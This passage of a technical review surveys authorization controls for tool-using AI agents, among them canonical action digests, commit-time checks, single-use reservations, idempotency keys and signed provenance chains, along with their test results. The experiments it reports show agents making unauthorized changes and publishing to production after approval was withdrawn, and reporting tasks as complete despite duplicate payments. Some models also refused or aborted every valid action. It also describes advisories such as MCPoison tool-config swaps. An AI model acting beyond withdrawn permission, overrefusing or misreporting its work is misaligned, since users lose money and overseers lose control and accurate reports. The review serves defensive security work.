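Different tool calls can also have the same effect. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) therefore translates every proposal into a common description of an action before applying any policy. The description has seven fields: the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the scope of possible damage and the context. Faramesh discards the model's explanations, fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with standard terms and orders the fields, then computes the digest from the result.

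Fatmi gives the example of two calls that deploy a payments service. One uses the tool name "deploy", the service "payments" and the environment "prod". The other uses the action "release", the target "payments" and the environment "production". Both become the same canonical action with the same digest, so a rule about production deployments covers both. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes a similar translation into a capability, a target and an expected effect. It also records which document or tool result most directly caused the agent to propose the action.

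Faramesh's executor accepts an action only with a signed permit for that digest. The permit also identifies the policy version and system state used in the decision. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. These results fit poorly with the 99.93% coverage that Fatmi reports in normal operation. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid permit, so by that definition 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so the 0.07% may include attempts that the executor refused.

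Each equivalence is a security decision. "Release" and "deploy" may mean the same thing at one company, while at another a release makes the software available to customers. One of Fatmi's examples also removes a trailing space from an email's text and drops an empty metadata field. Removing the space is harmless in most emails, but a trailing space can be part of a password. Dropping the field is safe only if the email tool ignores it or the executor sends the canonical version instead of the original.

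Equivalence can also merge two actions that are meant to happen separately. Faramesh uses the digest to detect duplicates, and when 64 workers submitted the same action a million times, the action never ran twice. But if a company owed a supplier the same amount every month and the request had no invoice number or date, the second payment would have the same digest as the first and look like a duplicate. Fatmi lets policies permit repetition for chosen actions. A nonce in each grant avoids the problem, because the manager's second approval has a new nonce.

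These translations require accurate knowledge of each tool. Zhou and Zhang recommend machine-readable descriptions of what each tool call can do, so that an enforcement component can compare the possible effects with the approved policy. Someone has to update the descriptions whenever a tool changes. Even with up-to-date descriptions, a request's canonical form doesn't show that anyone wanted the action. Some injected actions got through Faramesh in SecureClaw's AgentDojo comparison.

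### Reading the facts again before a change

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that checks approvals before agents change cloud infrastructure. An admission service first approves a proposal and signs a certificate. The certificate contains the operation, the target, the parameters, the evidence used for the decision, a validity period, the policy version, a revocation number and a nonce. The agent has no credentials for making changes. Only the broker can obtain them, after checking the certificate.

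Suppose an agent gets a certificate to open port 443 in a firewall for one range of addresses. Before the change runs, someone decommissions that part of the network. The request still matches the certificate, but the broker checks the network's current state and refuses the request because that state has changed.

The comparison can be too strict. He and Yu let each certificate set how much change to tolerate, and tested a tolerance of zero. The broker then refused every request whose target had changed at all, even if only in a description or a tag. This affected 4.2% of requests in their simulated workload. In the invoice case, an accountant's comment on invoice 42 would cancel the manager's approval.

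Recording a nonce as used is also harder when the change happens in someone else's system. The broker's database and the cloud provider can't take part in one transaction, so a crash can leave one updated without the other. The broker therefore reserves the nonce first. If it crashes before contacting the provider, no change occurs and the agent needs a new certificate. If it crashes later, it checks with the provider whether the change took place. It does this with an idempotency token, a number that lets the provider recognize a repeated request. He and Yu caused 50 crashes, half of them before the broker contacted the provider, and found no duplicate changes. If the broker can't reliably check with a provider, it treats the certificate as used.

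The broker also refused all 1,000 cases in each of nine kinds of fault test, including altered requests, replays, outdated policies and changed targets. The checks added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. Reading the current state accounted for 62.3% of the delay on Amazon.

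The broker refreshes its record of revocations every five seconds, so a revoked certificate can still work briefly, for up to 5.2 seconds in tests. Cloud providers may also report slightly outdated state. To close these gaps completely, the service that makes the change has to check the condition in the same transaction, for example by paying only if the current version is still 3.

### What BSC-R binds besides the action

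The broker's comparison with current facts raises the question of which facts to compare. BSC-R, from Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, concentrates on the facts that give the agent its authority. When the system approves an action, it issues a witness, which plays the part of the grant in the invoice example:

τ = MACₖ(canon(a) ‖ canon(π(z_q)) ‖ n)

Here, a is the action, z_q is the security state at the time of approval and n is the nonce. MAC is a keyed digest such as HMAC, and k is its secret key. The function canon writes its input in canonical form, and ‖ concatenates the parts, so the canonical form has to mark where each one ends.

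The security state z has six components: the authorization, an epoch number that changes when authority changes, evidence about the required procedure, the policy's identity, the approval with its request, and the record of spent nonces. The state may contain details that don't affect the decision, so the projection π selects the ones that do. At commit, the sink writes the action in canonical form again, computes the projection from the current state, verifies the witness and confirms that the nonce is unspent. It also checks separate conditions, such as whether the authorization has been revoked. If everything passes, it spends the nonce and commits the effect together.

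An earlier version of BSC-R required the authorization object, the software record of a permission, to have the same identifier at commit as at approval. The system that produced these records could regenerate one with a new identifier without changing the permission, which caused BSC-R to refuse valid actions. For example, a permission service might restart over the weekend and replace the clerk's record 8377 with record 9104. The clerk could still pay the same invoices under the same policy, but the manager's approval would no longer work.

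The final projection therefore compares authorizations by their meaning. It includes the principal, the actor, the authority, the scope of any delegation, the policy's identity, digest and epoch, and a taint label for untrusted influence, but not the record's local identifier. Removing too much would be dangerous, since one person's authority could then be accepted in place of another's. The exact action and the nonce remain bound as before.

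### Testing partial bindings

Shu tested BSC-R on 10,302 tool calls that an agent had proposed in 2,847 attacked AgentDojo runs. The sink accepted all the calls when nothing changed. Shu then applied ten kinds of change to every call, including a different action, a revoked authorization, a new policy and a reused nonce, and the sink refused every altered call. Since Shu had chosen the changes to match the fields that BSC-R binds, the result mainly shows that the code works as designed.

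A second test used a separate program to change the state between approval and commit, without access to the verifier's results. Shu had discarded an earlier version of this test because its validation was circular. The new version produced 4,403 contexts in which the action was no longer valid and 5,899 in which it still was. Nothing had changed in 1,631 of the valid contexts. The other 4,268 contained harmless changes and tested whether BSC-R could ignore them.

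| What the sink checks | Invalid actions that ran, of 4,403 | Valid actions that ran, of 5,899 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the original approval | 4,403 (100%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| The action only | 2,665 (60.5%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| The state and authority only | 1,719 (39.0%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| Both, with the nonce | 0 | 5,899 (100%) |

Binding only the action would catch a changed payee but miss the clerk's loss of permission, while binding only the state and authority would do the reverse. The zero for full binding is a good result, although the changes were synthetic and their frequencies don't reflect those in a company.

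In the original AgentDojo runs, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time and the agent completed 80.6% of its tasks, with or without BSC-R. Like SecureClaw's executor, BSC-R can't detect a request that was already wrong when it was approved. Stricter rules reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% but also lowered task completion to 69.4%. Shu also trained a model to decide which actions should qualify for approval, but it refused all of them.

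Checking the witness took a median of 87 microseconds, but 21.1 milliseconds when the test included the persistent record of used authorizations. As with the Sovereign Execution Broker, the cryptography takes little time compared with storing or reading state.

### A quarter of the outside attacks

Shu then ran BSC-R on the suite of 3,460 scenarios from CONTINUITY, a system that carries security information from one component to the next. BSC-R allowed all 700 harmless actions. It also stopped all 1,200 invalid actions that involved facts in its projection, apart from replays, and handled all 160 replay cases correctly. Across the suite's full set of 2,560 attacks, however, 25% of the invalid actions took effect:

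| System | Attacks with an invalid effect |
|---|---|
| Simple check of the agreed action | 93.8% |
| Shu's reconstruction of CommitGuard, another commit-time design | 44.5% |
| BSC-R | 25.0% |
| CONTINUITY | 0.0% |

CONTINUITY had the advantage of running on its own suite. BSC-R had some advantage too, because an earlier run on the suite had revealed the problem with regenerated identifiers. Shu froze the new projection before the final run, but the suite had already influenced its design.

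BSC-R's failures involved facts outside its projection, such as where data came from, whether its release was valid, who had signed an earlier stage and whether the action had taken another path. The digest calculation worked correctly in these cases, but a verifier can't enforce a fact that it neither binds nor checks. For example, invoice 42 may be payable only because a second employee confirmed the supplier's bank details by phone. If neither the grant nor the sink's checks include that confirmation, the payment will still go through after the employee withdraws the confirmation.

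## Checking that an approval is complete, current and not used twice

Facts like that phone confirmation are often stored in different services. The manager's approval of invoice 42 is in an approval service, the current version of the invoice is in the accounting system, and the record of the phone call is in the software that runs the workflow. If the manager withdraws the approval on Sunday and the agent pays on Monday, the request digest still matches, because it covers only the request. A check that the invoice is still at version 3 also passes.

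*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. The sink may make a change permanent only if at least one complete justification, current at that moment, covers that exact change.

### Five kinds of evidence

A justification can contain five kinds of evidence. For invoice 42, they might be:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
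|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with authority allowed this exact effect and hasn't withdrawn permission | The manager's approval |
| Premise | A fact behind the approval is still true | The invoice is still at version 3 |
| Dependency | The necessary earlier steps are complete | A second employee has confirmed the bank details |
| Binding | The request about to run is the one the grant covers | $4,200 to the supplier's account |
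| Eligibility | This route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the clerk's task |

For each type of action, the builder writes a policy listing the evidence that action needs. Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the other three kinds of evidence are optional. Each service signs its own claim and includes the identifier of the justification that the claim belongs to. The agent can pass these identifiers along but can't create or alter the claims.

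A justification J is valid if it meets eight conditions, where ∧ means "and":

Valid(J) = Shape ∧ Trusted ∧ Coherent ∧ Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible

Shape means J has exactly one entry for each kind of evidence in the policy. Trusted means every claim comes from a service entitled to make it, and Coherent means all the claims name J. The other five conditions test the grant, premise, dependency, binding and eligibility, in that order, at commit time.

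An action can have several justifications, for example if two managers approved the same payment. One valid justification is enough, so if one manager withdraws approval, the payment can still go ahead on the other's. But that justification has to meet every condition by itself. A weaker check, which only tests whether there is a current claim of each kind, would accept a grant from one justification combined with a premise from another.

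### Ticket 42 and ticket 99

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the conditions with support tickets. Approval 3 lets an agent change the status of ticket 42, which was at version 7 when the approver agreed. If the agent submits the same change for ticket 99, the approval is still live and both tickets are unchanged, but the binding fails because the approval is for ticket 42.

The second failure involves only ticket 42. Someone updates it to version 8, and an approver gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws that approval. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3.

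| Justification | Grant | Premise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From approval 3 | Live | Version 7, out of date | Invalid |
| From approval 4 | Withdrawn | Version 8, current | Invalid |
| Mixed from both | Live, from approval 3 | Version 8, from approval 4 | Passes a check of each kind separately |

Santos-Grueiro calls the mixed case "evidence pooling". Every claim in it is genuine and current, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. It fails only one of the eight conditions, Coherent, because its claims refer to different justifications. An attacker could create this mixture without forging anything, and a careless component could create it by accident.

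A simpler remedy is to write the ticket's version into the grant, which works when the approval service has the version. Naming the justification in every claim also covers facts that the service can't confirm. Pooling appears only in Santos-Grueiro's constructed cases, so there is no evidence yet that it has caused a real incident.

### Seventeen flaws in released products

Simpler approval failures are well documented. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had already fixed. Thirteen concern the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, two concern the code editor Cursor, and two concern the coding agent Claude Code.

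In five cases, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw, where a caller could get approval to run `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new contents under the old approval. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) describes another, where the approved working directory was a link that could point somewhere else by the time the command ran. OpenClaw could also run a different program from the one approved after a change to the search path, or run a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy.

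The fifth case was in Cursor. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an attacker with write access to a shared code repository could wait for a collaborator to approve a harmless tool configuration, then replace it with a malicious command. Cursor ran the new command without requesting approval again. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) call the flaw MCPoison, after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

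In the other twelve, what ran differed from what the person had approved even without a change after approval. Cursor's installation dialog hid some of a command's arguments. OpenClaw accepted an approval on a different machine from the one it was given for, and reused a command's approval in a different directory. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch whose name matched the approved commit, instead of from the commit.

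Commit-time authorization would not have automatically prevented all 17 flaws. In 14 cases, the vendor's fix checks something that every policy must include, such as the scope of the grant or the exact arguments. In the other three, the builder would have had to list the script's contents, the search path or the link's target as a premise. A system whose builder forgot to list the script's contents would have the same flaw as OpenClaw. The advisories also can't show how common such flaws are, since most concern one product and Santos-Grueiro chose which condition each one violated.

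### Checking at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate implements the rule in software. Trusted code collects the claims directly from the services, and CommitGate selects the first complete justification. This selection is provisional because someone could withdraw the approval a moment later, so the sink checks again in the same transaction as the write.

When the approval service and the sink have separate databases, no single transaction covers both. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact effect on one version of the object. The sink then marks the reservation as used and makes the change in one step.

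To compare this with simpler checks, Santos-Grueiro sent 300 requests to a ticket service whose approvals were in a separate service. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed. Every combination in the table gave the same result each time:

| What happened to the approval | Check of the ticket's version | Recheck of both services before the write | CommitGate with a reservation |
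|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change made | Change made | Change made |
| Ended before the check | Unauthorized change | Refused | Refused |
| Ended just after the check | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change | Refused |
| A new approval replaced it | Change made | Change made | Change made |

A sink that performs the whole check itself is equally safe, but CommitGate reports which evidence is missing and lets several services share the selection code.

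A reservation can outlive the approval behind it. In one test with simulated time, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The source approval ended at tick 11, but the sink still accepted the reservation at tick 12. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the sink can act on the reservation up to τ + 2ε seconds after issue. To stop the sink sooner, the approval service must be able to cancel reservations, or both services must take part in the commit.

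Very short reservations can expire before use. With sixteen workers changing different tickets on cloud machines, about 96% of requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all sixteen tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, because its change advanced the ticket's version and invalidated the other reservations. The refusals were correct, but agents that share a busy object would constantly need new approvals.

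CommitGate's selection step took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check with the same evidence. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds, mostly to issue and consume the reservation. Those steps would take about as long with a simpler authorizer, so a builder introducing reservations for the first time would add more latency than the sub-millisecond difference.

### Five models and a withdrawn approval

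Careful agents might notice that they have lost permission and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks with five models, whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how often the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change when nothing at the sink prevented it:

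| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some requests as possible cyberattacks. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed the notices they received, but only GPT regularly used the status tool. Without a signal, the agents often missed changes that their ordinary reading tools would have revealed.

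The models were also unreliable in a separate test, in which software labeled each action as still valid or not and the model then committed or aborted it. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid actions. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones.

Ordinary measures of success don't show whether an agent acted after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the customer's permission just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave full credit because the final database matched the expected result.

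### OpenHands and LangChain

In the OpenHands test, an agent worked from a bug report to repair an old bug in the Python library Requests and publish the fix. OpenHands is an open-source system for coding agents. The release owner withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published to production in all 12 of their runs, and the code passed its tests each time.

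With CommitGate and an atomic check of the grant, none of the 12 runs published to production. In 11, the agent used a separate approval to publish to staging instead, and in the other it stopped. The instructions named staging as the fallback, so the result doesn't show that agents would find a permitted alternative on their own. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the task even with a valid approval.

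LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a component that pauses a tool call until a person approves it. When the run resumes, LangChain executes the call without rereading the approval or the object. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the object during the pause in 23 runs, and LangChain made all 28 unauthorized writes that followed. The model gets no turn between the approval and the write, so a more careful model would not have helped. With CommitGate added, the same 28 writes failed.

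One unauthorized write happened without outside interference. All five models proposed two changes to the same ticket in one message, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, but LangChain still made the second change, even though its approval was no longer current.

In these tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so changes to irrelevant fields caused refusals, as they did with the Sovereign Execution Broker. Narrower premises avoid this but require deciding in advance which fields matter.

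### What the Lean proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove three main results about a model of the system. First, every change the sink commits has a complete, valid justification when it is committed. Second, if the policy also requires a premise, the change has a live grant issued for the object's current version. Third, a reservation works only once, and only for its own effect.

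The first result assumes that every protected write goes through the sink and that the check and the write are one indivisible step. It does not cover facts the policy leaves out. The second result also requires honest services and a unique identifier for each justification. A service is honest if it signs at most one claim of each kind per justification and the premise names the version that was current when the approver agreed. If two justifications share an identifier, the pooled evidence for ticket 42 becomes valid.

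The model represents a signature as a yes-or-no flag and leaves out crashes, policy changes and the Python code that ran in the experiments. The two prototypes that work across services don't meet the honesty condition. In one, the premise refers to the version the agent saw instead of the version in the approval record, and the two versions matched only because the experiment kept them the same. The second result therefore doesn't cover the cross-service software Santos-Grueiro tested.

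### One confirmation, two transfers

Commit-time authorization alone doesn't use up an approval. If a change advances the version named in the approval, an immediate repeat fails. But a bank transfer may leave the invoice's version unchanged, in which case the same approval would justify a second transfer.

Single-use tokens seem to solve this, but Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe how they can fail:

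1. A user confirms a $500 transfer once.
2. The issuer creates a single-use token, z₁, and the transfer succeeds.
3. The network loses the acknowledgement, so the agent doesn't know that it succeeded.
4. The agent requests the same transfer again.
5. The issuer knows that z₁ has been spent but has no record linking the new request to the earlier confirmation. It creates a fresh token, z₂, and the user pays $1,000.

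An agent that gets two tokens from one authorization can use each token only once and still act more often than the user allowed. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. Putting a nonce in each grant doesn't prevent it if the agent can obtain a second grant from the same confirmation.

### How CapLease records a confirmation

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, counts uses of the confirmation instead of uses of the token. It describes an authorization with three values:

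α = (σ, e, b)

Here, σ is the action, including the user, the operation, its full arguments and the target. The value e identifies the confirmation, and b is the number of times the user allowed the action (1 for the transfer). A durable database permits only one record for each pair of σ and e. When the agent asks again, CapLease finds the existing record and grants no new use.

Each permitted use goes through three states:

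1. Issued. The record exists and the use is available.
2. Prepared. CapLease changes the state in one atomic step, so only one of several competing workers can claim the use. It also computes an idempotency key from the record, the use and the tool.
3. Committed. The bank has returned a receipt with the same key.

The idempotency key serves the same purpose as the Sovereign Execution Broker's idempotency token. If CapLease crashes in the prepared state, it can't determine whether the bank has paid, so it sends the same request again with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it recognizes the key and returns the original receipt. Otherwise, it makes the payment.

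The key and the confirmation's identifier both have to stay the same across retries. If the approval screen assigned a new identifier whenever it reloaded, one decision by the user could authorize two transfers.

Delegation can also allow one authorization to be used more than once. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. CapLease takes each delegated use out of the parent's budget, so only one of the two agents could buy.

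Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with a Server Ledger they built with the same records, states and keys. CapLease gives the executor a signed description of the authorization, whereas the Server Ledger gives it only a reference and looks up the rest on the server. The two systems prevented the same failures in every matched test. The protection comes from the durable record, so a company that already has a central approval database could add these states to it without adopting a new kind of token. A signed description is mainly useful when separate components need to inspect the authorization.

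### How often agents ask twice

Xu and colleagues measured repeated requests in 10,152 trajectories, covering 282 high-risk actions, three families of models, four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of them:

| What the agent experienced | Repeated requests |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
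| Delegation or restart | 24% |

An issuer that tracked only individual tokens granted a new one for all 4,036 repeated requests, as its design implies. CapLease and the Server Ledger granted none, and the legitimate first action always succeeded. The 39.8% is the rate of repeated requests after deliberately created uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how often agents pay twice in ordinary transfers.

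CapLease can detect a repeat only if it recognizes that two calls mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, drawn from 27 high-risk tools. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that CapLease treated as different from 13.9% to 0.9%, or about three pairs. It never treated calls with different effects as the same, but a test of 324 pairs could easily miss a true error rate of up to about 1%.

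The pairs compare one call with another, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may replan after a timeout by splitting the request or switching tools. Suppose it replaces the $500 transfer with two of $250. CapLease would refuse them under the old confirmation, which covers a different action. The agent could then ask the user to confirm the smaller transfers, and the user might agree without knowing that the $500 transfer had already gone through.

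Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the system in 12,000 test schedules. No payment happened twice as long as the sink honored the key. When the sink ignored the key, duplicates appeared if the system crashed after the effect but before the receipt. The states added an average of 0.92 milliseconds.

Wrong tool descriptions were far more damaging. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action, because the system skipped its checks on those tools.

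### Withdrawing an approval from work in progress

CapLease records withdrawals of approval and preparations of transfers in the same database, so one always comes before the other. If the user withdraws approval when the transfer has been issued but not prepared, the transfer can't start. If the transfer has already been prepared, recovery continues because the bank may have received the request.

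Revoking a login token doesn't stop a request that has already been sent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has queued a message and reserved something with an outside provider. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the process exit, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found similar gaps in several popular agent frameworks, where cancelled work could still take effect and resuming a paused run could repeat finished work.

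Zhu and Wang's solution places a fence at each sink. The operator first retires the old authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each sink then refuses requests that depend on that authority, and the system accounts for everything the sinks accepted earlier and every message still in transit between services. A worker that serves two users can continue working for the second only after explicitly switching to that user's authority.

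The final answer can be "stopped", "not stopped" or "indeterminate". In a small test without real providers, a late action went through in all three runs that used only cancellation or only retired the old authority. Late actions failed in the runs that also had a fence, including after a restart. If a provider offers no status query, fence, expiry time or final receipt, the answer stays indeterminate, however long the operator waits.

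### When an outside service offers neither guarantee

Commit-time authorization needs a sink that can check and write in one step. CapLease needs one that honors idempotency keys. A company can add both features to its own ticket system but not to a supplier's website.

Without an atomic check, the builder can only narrow the gap between check and use. The executor can reread the approval and the invoice just before sending the payment, and reject an old approval. If the accounting system can lock invoice 42 while the payment is pending, at least the invoice can't change during the gap.

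Duplicates are harder to avoid. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes with nine models on simulated services for billing, email and other work. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. Six frontier models duplicated the action at these rates:

| What happened to the request | Duplicated |
|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the service reported an error | 8% |
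| It was delayed and ran after the agent had moved on | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models did well with lost replies because they usually checked for the payment before trying again. That doesn't work if the first request is still on its way. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can solve this. A request that has vanished and one that will arrive late look the same to the agent until the late one arrives. An agent that always completes the task when the request has vanished must eventually send the payment again. If the delay is long enough, it will also send it again when the first request is only late, and pay twice.

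Waiting helps if the service has a known limit on how late a request can run. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour did so in only 84%. When services accepted keys and software attached them automatically, the rate was 94% and the process took far less time.

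If a service accepts keys, the executor should assign one to each intended action and reuse it when retrying. No delayed request was duplicated when agents resent it with the original key. Both agents that made up a new key for the retry caused a duplicate, including one that added "-retry1" to the old key.

For services without keys, a builder should first turn off automatic retries in the client software. In Li's tests, automatic retries reduced the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated the request before the model saw any error. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, instead check whether the action took effect, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as possible answers, and allow a retry only if the answer is "false". They acknowledge that without keys a small window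 for duplicates remains, and Li's proof explains why "false" can be wrong.

A payment whose outcome is unknown should stay recorded as possibly paid. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its authorization and the amount it reserved until the service confirms the outcome. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that the caller must follow up on the original request and not submit an equivalent one, even through another interface. For example, an agent that gets no reply from a bank's API shouldn't retry the payment on the bank's website.

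When the executor can't tell whether an action has already happened, it should ask a person. Li found that frontier models duplicated 13% of actions on services that offered no way to look up the result, compared with 28% to 31% of other actions without keys where they could look it up. When they couldn't, the models usually asked the operator, who could find out what had happened. Adding software that is supposed to check the result can discourage models from asking. When Li added such a layer, GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often after delayed requests, and its duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50% to 71%.

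The executor also has to report duplicates itself. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A clerk who read only that report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

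## Keeping the binding intact across components and agents

Most of the checks described so far happen either when someone approves a request or when the sink carries it out. Between those two points, a memory service might store the clerk's payment task, a policy gateway approve it, and an adapter translate it into the bank's format. All three can pass their own tests and the payment can still go wrong, because one of them drops or rewrites something the next one needs. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call this "security-context discontinuity" and describe a system of the same name to prevent it. Both founded ZAST.AI, a security company.

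### A merchant's name and an attacker's account

In their example, a policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 from account 17 to `alias:merchant:9`, based on a verified invoice. The bank needs an account number, so an adapter looks up the alias. A compromised adapter returns `bankacct:attacker` and signs the result. The usual checks all pass:

| Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| The adapter's signature | The adapter really did produce this request |
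| A list of permitted tools | The operation is still `payment.transfer` |
| A permit for the exact request | The system issued the permit after the lookup, so it covers the attacker's account |

Issuing the permit before the lookup doesn't help, because then even the merchant's real account number would fail to match. The pipeline still lacks evidence that the account belongs to the merchant the gateway approved.

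Dropping a label can do as much harm. Suppose the sink rejects account numbers that came from emails, but the adapter's output format has no field for labels. The sink can no longer distinguish trusted account numbers from untrusted ones, so it must reject both or risk paying the wrong account. A component can also widen a delegation, for example by turning permission to pay invoice 42 into permission to pay any invoice. Requiring every component to sign its output solves none of these problems, because a faulty component can sign a faulty result.

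### How CONTINUITY carries the evidence

CONTINUITY treats the language model as an attacker that may propose anything. Trusted parties and the components along the way produce a chain of signed records, and a fixed-rule verifier checks the whole chain before the sink acts:

1. Root grant. A trusted issuer signs a grant that names the clerk, the agent, the task, the permitted tools, limits on individual fields, the policy version and an expiry time. A separate trusted entry point signs the first version of the request.
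2. Field provenance. A signed manifest ties individual fields to their sources and to digests of their values. The amount and the destination can therefore have different labels.
3. Typed release. If a protected field came from an untrusted source, a trusted validator has to sign a release for that one value.
4. Component contract. Each component's contract lists the fields and earlier guarantees it requires, the fields it must leave alone and the changes it may make. The company's configuration fixes which component may sign at which stage.
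5. Transition receipt. After its step, the component signs a receipt with digests of the request before and after. The verifier works out for itself which fields changed.
6. Transformation witness. Each permitted change to a security field needs signed evidence from an independent party, such as a directory of merchants.
7. Final permit. The verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact final request. Immediately before acting, the sink checks the caller, the request, the current policy, any revocations, the expiry time and whether someone has already used the permit.

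The root grant needs its own signer because the later checks compare each step only with the one before it. In the first version of the software, an ordinary component could sign its own starting request with any level of authority, and no later step would have shown an increase.

For the alias, the verifier takes the value v before the lookup, the value v′ after it and the directory's witness w, and requires:

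v = w.alias ∧ v′ = w.resolved

The verifier also checks that the witness belongs to this task and this component and has not expired. The compromised adapter fails verification because the directory never signed a record linking merchant 9 to the attacker's account. But the verifier can't check whether the directory's records are correct.

### Releasing the amount on invoice 42

Suppose the amount on invoice 42 comes from a PDF that the supplier emailed. The PDF is untrusted, but the agent needs the amount to pay the invoice. FIDES can limit how much information an untrusted value carries, whereas a typed release approves one specific value for one field.

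Zheng and Yang's sample configuration allows up to $10,000 under the root grant but only $200 through a release. Invoice 42 is for $4,200, so assume the company has raised the release limit to $5,000. The amount then passes through these steps:

1. The manifest records that `/action/parameters/amount_cents` contains 420000 and that the value came from this PDF.
2. A trusted validator reads the PDF and signs a release. The release contains digests of the PDF and the value, the target field, the permitted range, the clerk, the agent, the task, the operation, the tool and an expiry time.
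3. The verifier finds the amount in the first version of the request, computes its digest and compares it with the manifest and the release. It also checks that the amount is within the range.
4. The memory service, the gateway and the adapter pass the request on. Their contracts don't let them change the amount, so it must be the same after every step.
5. The permit covers the final request, including the amount, and the sink compares the two before paying.

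If the agent raised the amount to $4,800, the payment would still be within the range, but the digest would no longer match. The agent couldn't reuse the release for another $4,200 invoice either, because the digest of the PDF would differ. Without a release, the verifier would refer the payment to a person instead of rejecting it.

The validator is the weak point. If it misread the PDF, or if a fraudster had edited the PDF before the validator saw it, CONTINUITY would pass the wrong amount to the bank unchanged.

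### Seven conditions for an unbroken chain

Zheng and Yang give seven conditions under which separate controls add up to a guarantee about the final effect:

| Condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Authenticated origin | Trusted parties signed the grant and the first request, and the request stays within the grant |
| 2. Contract compatibility | Earlier steps have established everything that each component relies on |
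| 3. Context continuity | Every security field is unchanged or has a valid witness for its change |
| 4. Non-amplification | Authority grows only through a new grant, untrusted data keeps its label, and every protected field from an untrusted source has a release |
| 5. Action binding | The permit and the sink refer to the same complete request |
| 6. Fresh finality | Just before acting, the sink confirms that the authorization is current and unspent |
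| 7. Complete mediation | Every route to the effect goes through such a sink |

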